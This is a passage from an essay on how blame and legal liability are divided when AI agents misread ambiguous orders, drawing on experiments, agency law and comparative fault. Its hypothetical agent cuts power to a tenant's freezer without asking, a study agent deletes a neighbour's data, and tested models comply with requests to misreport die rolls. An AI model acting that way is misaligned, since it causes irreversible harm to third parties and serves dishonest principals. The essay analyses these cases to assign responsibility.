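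Experiments on automated cars give the idea some support. Awad and colleagues (2020) described crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. When only one of them made a mistake, participants put most of the blame on that one. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more. On a 100-point scale combining blame and causal responsibility, the difference was about 17 points in each of the first two studies, which had 786 and 382 participants. It was much smaller in some of the others, and under 3 points in the largest, which had 2,000 participants. Participants blamed the human more when both made mistakes in all five studies, but the size of the difference evidently depends on the scenario and the sample.

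A human who makes a real mistake may deserve that extra blame. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, came closer to testing Elish's claim, because they also measured how much control people thought the driver had. Their 250 participants each read one of five versions of a story in which a car drives itself for a long time, meets a situation it can't handle and tells the driver to take over at once, but the driver fails. In some versions the driver had been reading the news, and in others the driver's mind had wandered.

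Participants recognized that a distracted driver was less aware and less able to avoid the crash, but on a 100-point scale they still rated the driver about 65 points more responsible than the car and 56 points more responsible than the manufacturer. They did not blame the driver less for being less able to avoid the crash, and they blamed mind-wandering about as much as deliberate distraction. One could argue that drivers who let their attention slip are to blame for being less able to respond. That is harder to defend for mind-wandering, which is a predictable effect of asking someone to watch a machine for hours.

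In two studies in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), participants blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers in comparable situations. These studies compared a car driving itself with a person driving, whereas a moral crumple zone involves a human and a machine in the same failure.

A user accused of writing a bad prompt only partly fits Elish's description. The warehouse owner is the nearest human, and it is convenient for the developer to blame the owner's unclear instruction when the product ships with approvals off. But the owner had far more control than a pilot or driver with seconds to react. The owner had time to choose the words and could have changed the settings, so some of the blame placed on the owner is deserved.

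Experiments can partly show how much a clearer prompt would have helped. In the maintenance experiment by Ji and colleagues, agents did far better when the instruction named the target exactly, but roughly a third of their actions still went wrong, so a harmful result doesn't prove that the prompt was bad. This is easy to forget in hindsight. After the food has spoiled, the missing words "except the cold store" are obvious, but on Friday evening they were one of dozens of exceptions the owner might have listed.

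The description fits much better if someone other than the owner typed the message. Suppose the owner requires a night porter to use the agent, gives the porter no training, and keeps the settings locked. If the porter types the same words, the porter is the nearest human but has hardly any control, while the people who chose the product and its settings are out of sight. A user who has to click "approve" forty times an evening is in a similar position, because the fortieth click makes the user look in charge but adds very little real control.

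### Leaving an order vague on purpose

Users can also avoid some of the blame they deserve by giving deliberately vague instructions. According to tradition, Henry II of England asked in 1170 who would rid him of a troublesome priest. Four knights then killed Archbishop Thomas Becket, and the king could say he had never ordered it.

Suppose the warehouse owner types the same sentence as before, but wants the tenant gone and expects the agent to treat the cold store as unused. By the two conditions, this owner is much more to blame than the careless one, because they foresaw the harm and used the agent to cause it. The vague wording is a second wrong, since it is meant to deceive whoever investigates.

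The best evidence that people behave this way is *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025). Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the numbers themselves. Others delegated the reports to a machine by writing a rule for each possible roll, choosing example reports for the machine to learn from, or setting a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The first study had 597 participants. The second, with 801, let people choose whether to delegate and had almost the same results.

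| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | about 95% |
| By writing explicit rules | about 75% |
| By choosing example data | about 50% |
| By setting a goal on the dial | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to moral discomfort, since someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" has to see themselves as a cheat, while someone who turns a dial towards profit does not. The 15% figure needs some care, because any setting short of full accuracy counted as at least partial cheating. But the result held when the researchers changed the dial's labels, and a few ambiguous settings could not easily account for so large a drop.

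The results were less dramatic for written instructions than for the dial. When 390 participants wrote instructions in their own words, they classed about 25% of them as requests to cheat, close to the rate for explicit rules. They did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked people. Outside raters put the figure at 40%, mostly because they saw more requests for partial cheating. Some of that difference may come from hints that the writers preferred not to classify as requests to cheat. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one such hint, in which a participant told the agent to do what it thought right and added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

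An AI agent may also be a more convenient accomplice than a person. Köbis and colleagues found that about half of the human agents in their study refused instructions to cheat fully, although they stood to earn money by complying. Three of the four language models tested complied 98% of the time, and the fourth 79%. Those models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the instruction reduced compliance more than any other safeguard tested. Whatever the current rates, when an AI agent fills in an ambiguous instruction without asking, the principal never has to spell out what they want, as they would if a human subordinate balked.

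People wanted to distance themselves from their own wrongdoing before AI existed. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment in which people dividing money with someone else tended to choose human agents who would give the least away. The paper's own finding, however, was that delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative in a game about avoiding a shared loss, so delegation evidently doesn't corrupt people in every setting. The danger seems greatest where a principal gains from a wrong and the interface lets them avoid naming it. This also gives developers some responsibility for offering a "maximize profit" dial.

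Ambiguity can also benefit the person who receives an order. Sophie Bridgers and colleagues have studied loopholes, in which someone deliberately does what was said instead of what was meant. In their experiments, adults distinguished loopholes from both obedience and disobedience, and expected people to use them when their goals conflicted with those of the person giving the order and open refusal would have bad consequences for them. In related studies with 723 participants, children expected a loophole to get them into less trouble than disobeying. The cold-store agent did not exploit a loophole in this sense, because it had no conflicting goal. A product developer who points out that the agent followed the literal instruction is closer to exploiting one.

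That defence may not persuade many people. In *The letter versus the spirit of the law* (2014), Garcia, Chen and Gordon found that people consider someone culpable for violating the perceived intention of a law, even when that person has not technically broken it. If the same holds for instructions, "I never told it to do that" should not protect a principal who plainly hoped for the result.

It is hard to tell a scheming owner from a careless one, because both typed the same words. Vague wording is weak evidence of scheming, since honest people are often vague. A motive is better evidence, and so is a sudden switch to vague wording by an owner who normally lists every circuit. What the owner did afterwards may be better still. An owner who read the list on Friday night, saw the cold store on it and did nothing can't claim there was a misunderstanding.

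### How people divide blame between users and AI agents

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested a case with the same structure as an ambiguous instruction, in which a user asks an AI system to make money and the system does so by hacking into bank accounts. In one experiment, about 160 participants each read one of three versions, which differed in how much the user had specified, and rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

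| Who chose what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both | 49 | 73 |

Participants thus blamed whoever chose the harmful means. Leaving the means open cut the user's blame by more than a third, which is the benefit a deliberately vague principal would want. That reduction also counts against the idea that the person who wrote the prompt always ends up in the crumple zone. But hacking is an obvious crime, and a user who asks for money has no particular reason to expect it. Switching off a freezer is a much more natural reading of "everything not in use", so participants might blame the warehouse owner more.

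Other results are hard to justify on any theory of blame. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, the user's blame in the middle version fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done exactly the same thing. Adding a developer who had skipped safety tests also lowered the user's blame but hardly changed the AI's. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame one party more without blaming another less. When a human did the hacking after an AI asked for money, the human's blame was 94, compared with 74 for an AI in the same role. That difference is easier to defend if one thinks that humans have a freedom to refuse that AI systems lack.

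Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied what happens to blame when people are no longer allowed to assign it to the AI. Their 199 American participants acted as mock jurors, each judging two of four scenarios. In one, which is close to the cold store case, a restaurant owner shares a web server with a neighbouring electronics shop owner and tells an AI agent, "Fix my restaurant's website; it has been slow all week!" The agent finds the server full, assumes that old order data is irrelevant and deletes it without asking. Most of the data belongs to the neighbour, who loses $100,000.

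Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that developed and deployed the AI, and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one scenario, and it received some in 37% of the judgments about the deleted data. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault, saying it had deleted important data without checking with anyone. Participants who attributed more planning or feeling to the AI systems they used gave only slightly more fault, if any, to the AI in the story.

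The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally bear fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again among the victim, the company and the user. In a scenario about a leaked manuscript, three people had originally assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another divided it among the remaining three in proportion to their existing shares. The third ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user, so the company's share fell when its AI was excluded.

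In 73% of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user took on some of its share once the AI was removed from the list. Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". Much of it is arithmetic, because three shares must be larger than four to reach the same total. After allowing for that, leakage remained in 27%. No comparison group divided the blame twice with the AI still on the list, so some of the movement may be people changing their minds. Calling it leakage also assumes that the AI's share belongs with the company, which Nguyen and colleagues use as a reference point but don't fully endorse.

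Blame can also fall on the victim, which Elish's account of the nearest operator leaves out. In the deleted-data scenario, participants assigned the shopkeeper 41% of the fault on average when the AI was not among the parties they could blame. The scenario made a high figure likely, because the shopkeeper had promised to manage the server and had ignored two emails recommending backups. People would probably judge the cold-store tenant, who ignored an alarm, similarly.

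These experiments can't establish who deserves blame, since most people might blame a driver who had no chance to react. They can predict how customers and jurors will respond, and expose influences on judgment that nobody would defend on reflection, such as whether a story describes an AI system as one component or two. They also suggest that people are fairly reliable at judging who is more to blame, but much less reliable at judging by how much. Nguyen and colleagues checked whether participants gave more fault to parties who, by the participants' own account, had a duty to prevent the harm and the ability to do so. The order was as expected in 84% of the pairs they compared, against 58% when the shares of fault were randomly shuffled. But when two parties were alike in both respects, their shares were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, against 27% by chance.

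## Ambiguous orders in agency law, and whether the rules reach software

Agency law, which governs those who act on behalf of others, such as brokers, banks and caretakers, already has rules for who pays when an order is misread. An agent who acts on a reasonable reading of an unclear order is generally not liable, even if the person who gave it meant something else. But the agent generally is liable if they should have seen that the order was unclear and had time to ask.

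### From a cargo of sugar to a duty to ask

The leading English case is *Ireland v. Livingston*, decided by the House of Lords in 1872. Livingston, a Liverpool merchant, wrote to agents in Mauritius asking them to ship him 500 tons of sugar within a price limit. He added that 50 tons more or less would not matter if it helped them find a suitable ship. The agents could buy only about 400 tons at that price, and shipped that amount. Livingston refused the cargo because he had meant a single load of roughly 500 tons. The agents had thought they could buy what was available and send it in parts. The House of Lords decided for the agents, holding that someone whose order has two possible meanings cannot disown an agent who acted in good faith on the unintended one.

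American courts adopted the same rule. The Supreme Court of Colorado (1935) held that if an agent interprets an order reasonably but not as the principal intended, the principal cannot shift the resulting loss onto the agent. The principal chose the words and could usually have chosen clearer ones.

The English Court of Appeal described a limit in *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), a dispute over a letter of credit. Lord Justice Robert Goff said that where an ambiguity is obvious from the document itself, an agent may well have to ask the principal what it means before acting, "if time permits". He thought this especially true given modern communications. In the 1860s, a letter from Mauritius took weeks to reach Liverpool, and the price of sugar could change before the reply arrived. Asking now takes very little time, so an agent today might have to query an order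 that the agents in Mauritius could act on without asking.

Lawyers call an ambiguity patent if the reader should notice it and latent if the reader has no reason to. For example, the order "lock up Unit 4" is latently ambiguous if the owner has two buildings known by that name and the caretaker has heard of only one.

In the United States, the usual reference is the Restatement, a summary of the common law. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, writes it, and courts often follow it although it is not legislation. Under section 44 of the second Restatement of Agency, which covers latent ambiguity, an agent may act on a reasonable belief about what the principal wants, even if the belief is wrong. The official comment covers patent ambiguity. An agent who should realize that an order has conflicting interpretations ordinarily has no authority to act on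 it and must ask.

The Supreme Court of Missouri applied both passages in *R. Rowland & Co. v. Leahy* (1978). David Leahy had told his broker to buy 1,000 shares of Occidental Petroleum when the market opened, but trading in the shares was suspended. The broker placed the order before trading resumed, which committed Leahy to a "pool" price of $18.25, although the shares were selling for $16 by the time he heard about it. Leahy said he had wanted the broker to wait, and refused to pay. The brokerage later sold the shares at $13.25 and sued him for the loss of about $5,000. The court agreed that the instructions could be read either way, but held that the brokerage had to bear the loss because the broker should have seen both readings and called Leahy. The Arizona Court of Appeals (1970) had similarly held that a title company with conflicting instructions about a property sale should have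 called its principal.

The third Restatement, from 2006, combines these ideas in a general test of authority. Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* reproduces, gives an agent authority to do what the principal's words designate or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the words are read as a reasonable person in the agent's position would have read them, given the context and the circumstances the agent had notice of.

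In cases of literal misexecution, an agent who knows what the principal meant cannot rely on the literal words, which rules out deliberately exploiting loopholes. Nor is an agent excused for failing to notice a patent ambiguity. The asking rule, c < p × L, fails when an agent wrongly puts p, its chance of error, near zero. A court would instead consider how much doubt a reasonable reader would have had.

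Judges can disagree about whether an agent should have questioned an order. In a 1926 case, a customer, Hilton, telegraphed his bank to stop a cheque, giving the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number. The bank paid the cheque. The Court of Appeal held that the bank should have suspected a mistake and asked. The House of Lords did not question the duty to take care, but found that the bank had not breached it.

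A clear instruction is treated very differently, as the UK Supreme Court explained in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023). Fraudsters had tricked Fiona Philipp into sending £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. She gave the instructions in person at a branch, and confirmed each payment when the bank telephoned to check. Her lawyers argued that the bank should have refused to pay if it had reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The court held that a bank acts as its customer's agent when it makes a payment, and that its duty to carry out a clear and valid instruction is strict. It has to use reasonable care only where the instruction is unclear or leaves it some choice about how to proceed. (An Act that Parliament passed shortly before the ruling provides for reimbursing victims of some frauds of this kind, but it does not cover international payments like these.)

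The warehouse owner's message is close to the opposite extreme. "Everything not in use" leaves the reader to decide what counts as use, how to check for it and which circuits to cut, so a human reader would have to take care at every step.

### If a caretaker had read the order

Suppose the owner had sent the same message to a human caretaker, who saw that the cold store's door had stayed shut, decided that nobody was using the room, and cut the power. Several claims could follow, and each depends on a different question.

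| Claim | What decides it |
|---|---|
| Owner against caretaker | Was the reading reasonable, and should the caretaker have asked? |
| Outsider against owner, in contract | Did the caretaker have authority to make the deal, or appear to have it? |
| Outsider against owner, in tort | Did the caretaker wrong the outsider while doing the owner's work? |

The owner would have a good case against the caretaker. The panel was labeled "cold store", the meter showed that the equipment was running, and any reasonable caretaker knows what a freezer room is for. A caretaker with doubts could have texted the owner. If the panel had been labeled only "circuit 14" and the caretaker had good reason to think that the room held furniture, the ambiguity would be latent, and under *Ireland* the owner would have to bear the loss. Even if the owner won, few caretakers could pay $100,000.

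Suppose Sebastian Heyneman had sent a human assistant to get him into Davos, and the assistant had agreed to the $31,000 sponsorship. The organizers could hold Heyneman to the contract if the assistant had actual authority under the test in section 2.02. Even without actual authority, he might be bound because the assistant had apparent authority. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an agent has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes the agent is authorized and that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. If Heyneman had introduced the assistant to the organizers as the person handling his arrangements, a private instruction to spend nothing would probably not protect him.

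Silence can also count against a principal. In *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), the High Court of Australia considered a document that could reasonably be read as letting agents make provisional contracts, which would stand unless the principals objected. Citing *Ireland*, it held that a jury could infer the principals' consent from their failure to object within a reasonable time. Someone whose agent works overnight therefore has reason to read its report the next morning and object promptly to anything they don't accept.

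The caretaker made no deal with the cold-store tenant, so the caretaker's authority to contract is irrelevant. The tenant's contract claim would rest on the lease. If the owner had promised uninterrupted power, the owner broke that promise, however reasonable the caretaker's mistake was.

The tenant could also sue the owner in tort, because an employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment. Under the third Restatement, that scope covers assigned work and any course of conduct that the employer controls, but not an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. The traditional terms come from *Joel v. Morison* (1834), a case about a servant driving his master's cart. An employer is still liable during a detour, which is a small departure from the job, but not during a frolic, which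 is a trip purely for the employee's own ends.

A caretaker who misreads an order while trying to carry it out is on neither a detour nor a frolic, so this part of the tenant's claim would be easy to prove. The owner would have a much better defence if the caretaker had cut the power to settle a private quarrel with the tenant. Breaking the employer's rules does not by itself take an employee outside the scope of employment. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company was liable for a driver who obstructed a rival's bus, even though it had expressly told its drivers not to.

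Vicarious liability would be less likely if the owner had hired an outside maintenance firm. The Restatement counts an agent as an employee only if the principal controls, or has the right to control, the "manner and means" of the work. An independent contractor agrees to produce a result and decides how to produce it, and the client is not usually liable for the contractor's negligence. There are exceptions, such as duties that the law does not allow the client to delegate. The client also remains liable for its own negligence, for example if it chose an incompetent contractor or gave a dangerously vague order.

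The tenant still has to prove that the caretaker did something wrong. With the panel marked "circuit 14", the caretaker might not have been negligent, and the owner would then not be liable for the caretaker's conduct. The tenant would instead have to show that the owner was personally careless, perhaps for failing to tell the caretaker about the food. *Ireland* protects a caretaker against the owner, but it does not stop the tenant from making that claim.

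### When software reads the order

None of these rules applies directly to an AI agent. In a textbook on agency law, Kleinberger (2011) states that a machine or computer program cannot be a legal agent, even when it acts as an intermediary.

The owner therefore has no claim against the software. When a human agent misreads an ambiguous order, the owner bears the loss if the misreading was reasonable, and the agent bears it if not. With software, the owner bears the loss in both cases, unless they can recover it from a developer or another party through contract, negligence or product liability. Software also loses no money when it fails to ask for clarification, so any incentive to make it ask has to apply to the companies that build and deploy it.

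Contract law has had less difficulty with automation, because courts can treat a program's actions as those of its user. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), an insurer's computer reinstated a lapsed car policy so that it covered an accident that had already happened. State Farm blamed the computer. The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit held the company to the policy, reasoning that a computer only follows the information and directions that people supply.

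Almost every US state has since adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute. Under section 14, "electronic agents" can form a contract with each other or with a person, even if nobody on the side using the software has reviewed the terms. The official commentary describes such a program as a tool and says that the person who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. It also recognizes that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act autonomously, and leaves courts free to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

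Section 10 of UETA lets a person undo a transaction if they made an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as ordering 100 shirts instead of 10, and the program offered no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must also report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return what they received and not have benefited from it. The section does not give the same right to a principal whose own agent misread an instruction. If UETA had governed the Davos sponsorship, Heyneman would have had to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

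UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, addresses the problem more directly in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no legal force until a country enacts it. The Model Law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties agreed otherwise. Under its article on unexpected actions, the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

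Heyneman would have a plausible argument on the first condition, though he gave an agent a very open goal and the means to pursue it. The second would depend on what the Swiss businessman knew. A seller who realizes they are negotiating with software, and that no human has agreed to the price, has more reason to be suspicious than one who thinks they are emailing a person. The article would not apply to the cold store, because it concerns dealings between parties to a contract, and the agent made no agreement with the tenant.

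### Whose knowledge counts

Whether a reading of an order is reasonable depends on what the reader knew, and it is hard to say what software knows. The cold-store agent could read the label and the meter. If a human caretaker had read them, the law would usually treat the owner as knowing what the caretaker knew. The law has no settled equivalent for data that an AI agent can access.

The fullest judicial discussion is in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a Singapore Court of Appeal decision about cryptocurrency trades made by computer programs. In 2017 a fault at the exchange Quoine cut off its supply of market prices. A program run by the trading firm B2C2 fell back on a preset price and sold Ether for about 250 times its market value in Bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. It argued that the buyers had never meant to trade at such a price, and that a contract cannot stand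 if one side is mistaken about a basic term and the other side knows it.

Four of the five judges held that the contracts were valid and, as Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports, that Quoine was liable for reversing them. Since programs have no beliefs, the majority examined the state of mind of B2C2's programmer. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the question was whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the offer, and had acted to take advantage of that. The trial judge had considered the programmer's knowledge only at the time of programming, but the majority considered it from then until the contract was formed. The majority found that the programmer lacked the necessary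 knowledge.

Jonathan Mance dissented. According to Asia Law Network's summary, he held that a court can set aside a contract made under a sufficiently fundamental mistake if the other party knew the relevant facts and behaved unconscionably. Mance thought the law should adapt to algorithmic trading. In his view, any reasonable trader who learned of these prices would have realized at once that something had gone badly wrong, and B2C2 should not keep the profit merely because no human was watching the trades.

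The majority's approach suits the programs in that case, which were deterministic: the same input always produced the same output. One person had written the fallback price and could explain it. Nobody wrote a rule for the cold-store agent that a closed door means an unused room. That reading came from the combination of the model developer's training, the product developer's standing instructions and the owner's message. A court looking for the person whose thinking produced it might find that nobody had thought about freezers. Mance's approach would be easier to apply, because it depends on what a sensible person would have concluded from the facts. It also resembles the Restatement's reasonable-reader test.

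### Wrongs against outsiders

Replacing the caretaker with software changes the tenant's tort claim more than any other claim. An owner whose employee carelessly cuts the power must compensate the tenant even if the owner did nothing wrong. Software cannot commit a tort, so under existing principles the owner could not be vicariously liable for what it does. The tenant would have to prove that a person or company was careless, or rely on the lease or product liability. A careful owner could therefore reduce their liability by replacing staff with software, while the tenant's risk stayed the same. Some bills would extend vicarious liability to close this gap.

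The gap in agency law is smaller than it looks, because people are usually closely involved in what the software does. A court could find the owner negligent for typing the vague order, leaving approvals off or not reading the list.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is often cited as proof that companies are responsible for their AI systems as they are for their staff. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot told him he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. Another page on the airline's website contradicted this, and Air Canada refused the discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

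The tribunal decided the case on narrow grounds. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, so the airline was liable for its own negligence and not vicariously for the chatbot's. Decisions of a small-claims tribunal don't set binding precedent, and giving a customer false information is a different failure from misreading an instruction. Still, the case shows that a company can expect little sympathy if it blames its software. Schneier also describes a German ruling from June 2026 that held Google liable for its AI search summaries and treated them as an expression of the company's own business.

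California has put part of this into law. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026 and applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. They cannot argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The bill defines AI to cover any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual environments, so it clearly includes a building-management agent.

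The law leaves all other defences in place. A defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The owner could not argue in defence that the agent had decided by itself to cut the power, but could argue that nobody could have foreseen such a reading, that the developer should have required approval for refrigeration circuits, or that the tenant ignored an alarm. The developer could blame the owner's wording. The tenant must still prove negligence or some other ground for liability.

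The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". It may be even narrower in practice, because it bars the argument that "the AI did this by itself" but not the argument that "we could not have foreseen that the AI would do this", and both can rest on much the same evidence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed labour unions among the bill's supporters, and the technology trade group TechNet and the state Chamber of Commerce among its opponents.

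### Whether a deployer should answer as an employer does

Schneier would go further than AB 316 and have the law treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company would be liable for errors made by human writers it hired, and would have to honour contracts signed by its human agent. Schneier argues that if using AI excused companies from these obligations, they would have a reason to replace careful people with careless software. In the cold store example, the owner chose the agent and benefits from the lower power bills, while the tenant cannot inspect it. Some businesses already accept this responsibility. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) mention a company whose chief executive honoured the wrong prices its software had quoted to customers.

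The main objection is that a deployer does not control an AI agent the way an employer controls an employee. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that agency law assumes one principal and one agent, whereas the companies that train the model, host it and build the product all shape how an AI agent behaves. The user cannot see or change most of what these companies do, yet it can affect how the agent handles an ambiguous instruction. In the maintenance experiment by Ji and colleagues, the same model asked roughly three times as often in one harness as in another, and the product developer chooses the harness. Under the Restatement's "manner and means" test, the warehouse owner looks more like the client of an independent contractor than an employer.

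The objection is a weaker reason to deny the tenant's claim. Employers do not control how their staff were raised or educated either, yet they are liable for staff mistakes they could not have prevented. Courts hold them liable partly because they control the work, but also because they benefit from it and can insure against the risk. The owner here also controlled the wording of the instruction, the agent's access to circuits and the approval setting.

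Cheong and colleagues also argue that the scope-of-employment test does not suit AI agents, which don't get drunk, tired or distracted by private motives. Courts have used such human failings to decide what falls within the scope of employment. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his ship opened valves that flooded part of a dry dock, and the court still held the government liable. It is hard to say what would count as a frolic for software. The question rarely arises in literal misexecution, because the agent is by definition trying to do its assigned job, but it is difficult when an agent pursues aims nobody gave it.

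The standard of care is a more troublesome issue. Courts can use professional norms, licensing rules and earlier cases to decide whether a lawyer or a broker was careless. Cheong and colleagues note that AI agents have nothing comparable, and that benchmarks rank models without defining acceptable conduct. A court could apply the standard of a reasonable human caretaker, under which cutting power to a running freezer is plainly careless. That standard works for mistakes a person might make, but it would be less helpful where software does better than people at most of the job and occasionally fails in ways no person would.

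Others want to use agency law without applying it to software directly. Kolt (2026) finds it useful for identifying problems such as discretion and divided loyalty, but doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents whose decisions are fast, numerous and hard to interpret. Desai and Riedl propose treating agency law as a list of harms to avoid, and preventing them through engineering. The duty to ask about a patent ambiguity might become a requirement that the product never cut a refrigeration circuit without confirmation. This would protect the tenant better than a lawsuit after the harm, but it does not settle who pays when the engineering fails, and it is unclear whether developers would think of the tenant. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that computer science and law both have well-developed ways of handling under-specified instructions,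 but that computer science has paid too little attention to loyalty and to third parties.

The comparison with staff seems to work better for the tenant's claim than for the dispute between the owner and the developers. It lets the tenant sue the owner, who chose to use the agent, without working out which company's training or settings caused the misreading. But it is a poor reason for leaving the whole loss with the owner, because the developers had already decided how readily the agent would ask questions, and outside companies don't usually decide that for an employee.

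## Comparative fault and how percentages become payments

Most courts today can assign each party, including the victim, a percentage of the fault and turn the percentages into payments, rather than leaving the whole loss with the owner or moving all of it to a developer. Unless the parties settle first, this system of comparative fault would probably determine how much of the $100,000 the cold-store tenant recovers.

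### From a complete bar to percentages

For a long time, a victim who had been even slightly careless recovered nothing. The rule goes back to *Butterfield v. Forrester*, an 1809 English King's Bench case. Forrester had put a pole across part of a road while repairing his house. Butterfield, riding fast one evening, hit the pole, although a witness said there was enough light to see it from a hundred yards away. Lord Ellenborough held that a claimant had to show both that the defendant was at fault and that the claimant had used ordinary care. Butterfield lost because he had not used ordinary care.

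Lawyers call a victim's own carelessness contributory negligence. Courts softened the rule barring careless victims from recovering damages by allowing recovery if the defendant had the last clear chance to prevent the accident. That exception would do little to help the cold-store tenant, who had the clearest chance of anyone to prevent the harm from Saturday morning onwards.

In the UK, Parliament ended the complete bar with the Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945. Courts now reduce the victim's damages by whatever they consider just, given the victim's share of the responsibility. The Supreme Court of California made a similar change in *Li v. Yellow Cab Co* (1975). Nga Li had turned left across three lanes of traffic, and a taxi entered the junction too fast on a yellow light and hit her. The trial judge found both drivers careless, so Li got nothing. The Supreme Court replaced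 the bar with a rule that divided liability by fault. It added that juries had often ignored the old rule and awarded careless victims a reduced sum.

*Li* adopted the "pure" form of comparative fault, in which a victim who is 90% at fault can still collect 10% of the loss. Most American states use a "modified" form, which bars recovery when the victim's share of fault is too high. A victim recovers nothing at 50% or more in Colorado, and at anything above 50% in Florida. Supporters of a threshold say it is wrong for someone who is mostly to blame to collect from someone who is less to blame. The court in *Li* objected that a victim at 49% would recover 51% of the loss while a victim at 50% would recover nothing, and pointed out that Wisconsin's threshold had led to many appeals over small differences in fault.

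State legislatures have recently preferred the threshold. Wilson Elser's *Florida's New Tort Reform Package* counts 34 states with some version of it before Florida joined them in 2023. Louisiana's *HB 431* (2025) ended that state's pure system from January 1, 2026. A few jurisdictions still use the complete bar. Edelman's *What Are We Comparing in Comparative Negligence?* (2007) listed the remaining ones as Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia.

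### What counts as carelessness

A defendant sued for negligence gets a share of the fault only if it failed to take reasonable care. American judges sometimes test this with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), which concerned a barge that broke loose while its attendant was ashore. The question was whether the barge company's own carelessness should reduce its damages. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is careless if it skips a precaution when

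B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it (more precisely, the amount by which the precaution lowers that probability), and L is the size of the harm. The asking rule has the same form, but it concerns what the software should do at one moment, while the Hand formula tests choices that people and companies made, some of them long before the harm.

The formula can be applied first to the owner's wording, using invented figures. If a vague order has a 1-in-10,000 chance of ruining the tenant's stock, the expected loss is $10. Adding "but leave the cold store on" takes a few seconds, so leaving it out looks careless. But on Friday evening the owner didn't know which exception would matter. If making the order safe meant going through all 40 circuits, that might take half an hour of the owner's time, worth $25. That is more than the expected loss,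 so the vague wording would not be careless under the formula.

Permissions differ from wording because one precaution covers every later instruction. If the owner gives the agent 100 such orders a year, the yearly chance of losing the stock is about 1%, and the expected loss is $1,000. Withholding access to the refrigeration circuit might take ten minutes, plus a walk to the switch on the rare occasions somebody wants the freezer off, so the owner would find it much harder to defend the permissions than the wording.

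The product developer makes its choice for all its customers. Suppose 2,000 of them have refrigeration and each faces the same 1% yearly risk. They would suffer about 20 losses a year, totaling $2 million. Suppose an approval step for refrigeration circuits costs $100,000 a year to maintain, and each customer answers ten extra questions a year at $2 each. The total burden is $140,000 a year, far less than the expected losses, so leaving the step out is careless. An agent that asked about all 40 circuits every weekend would cost those customers about $8 million a year in time. On these figures, the developer should make its agent ask about freezers but has no duty to make it ask about every circuit.

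The same test applies to the tenant. Even if nine out of ten temperature alarms are false, ignoring one to avoid a phone call leads to an average loss of $10,000.

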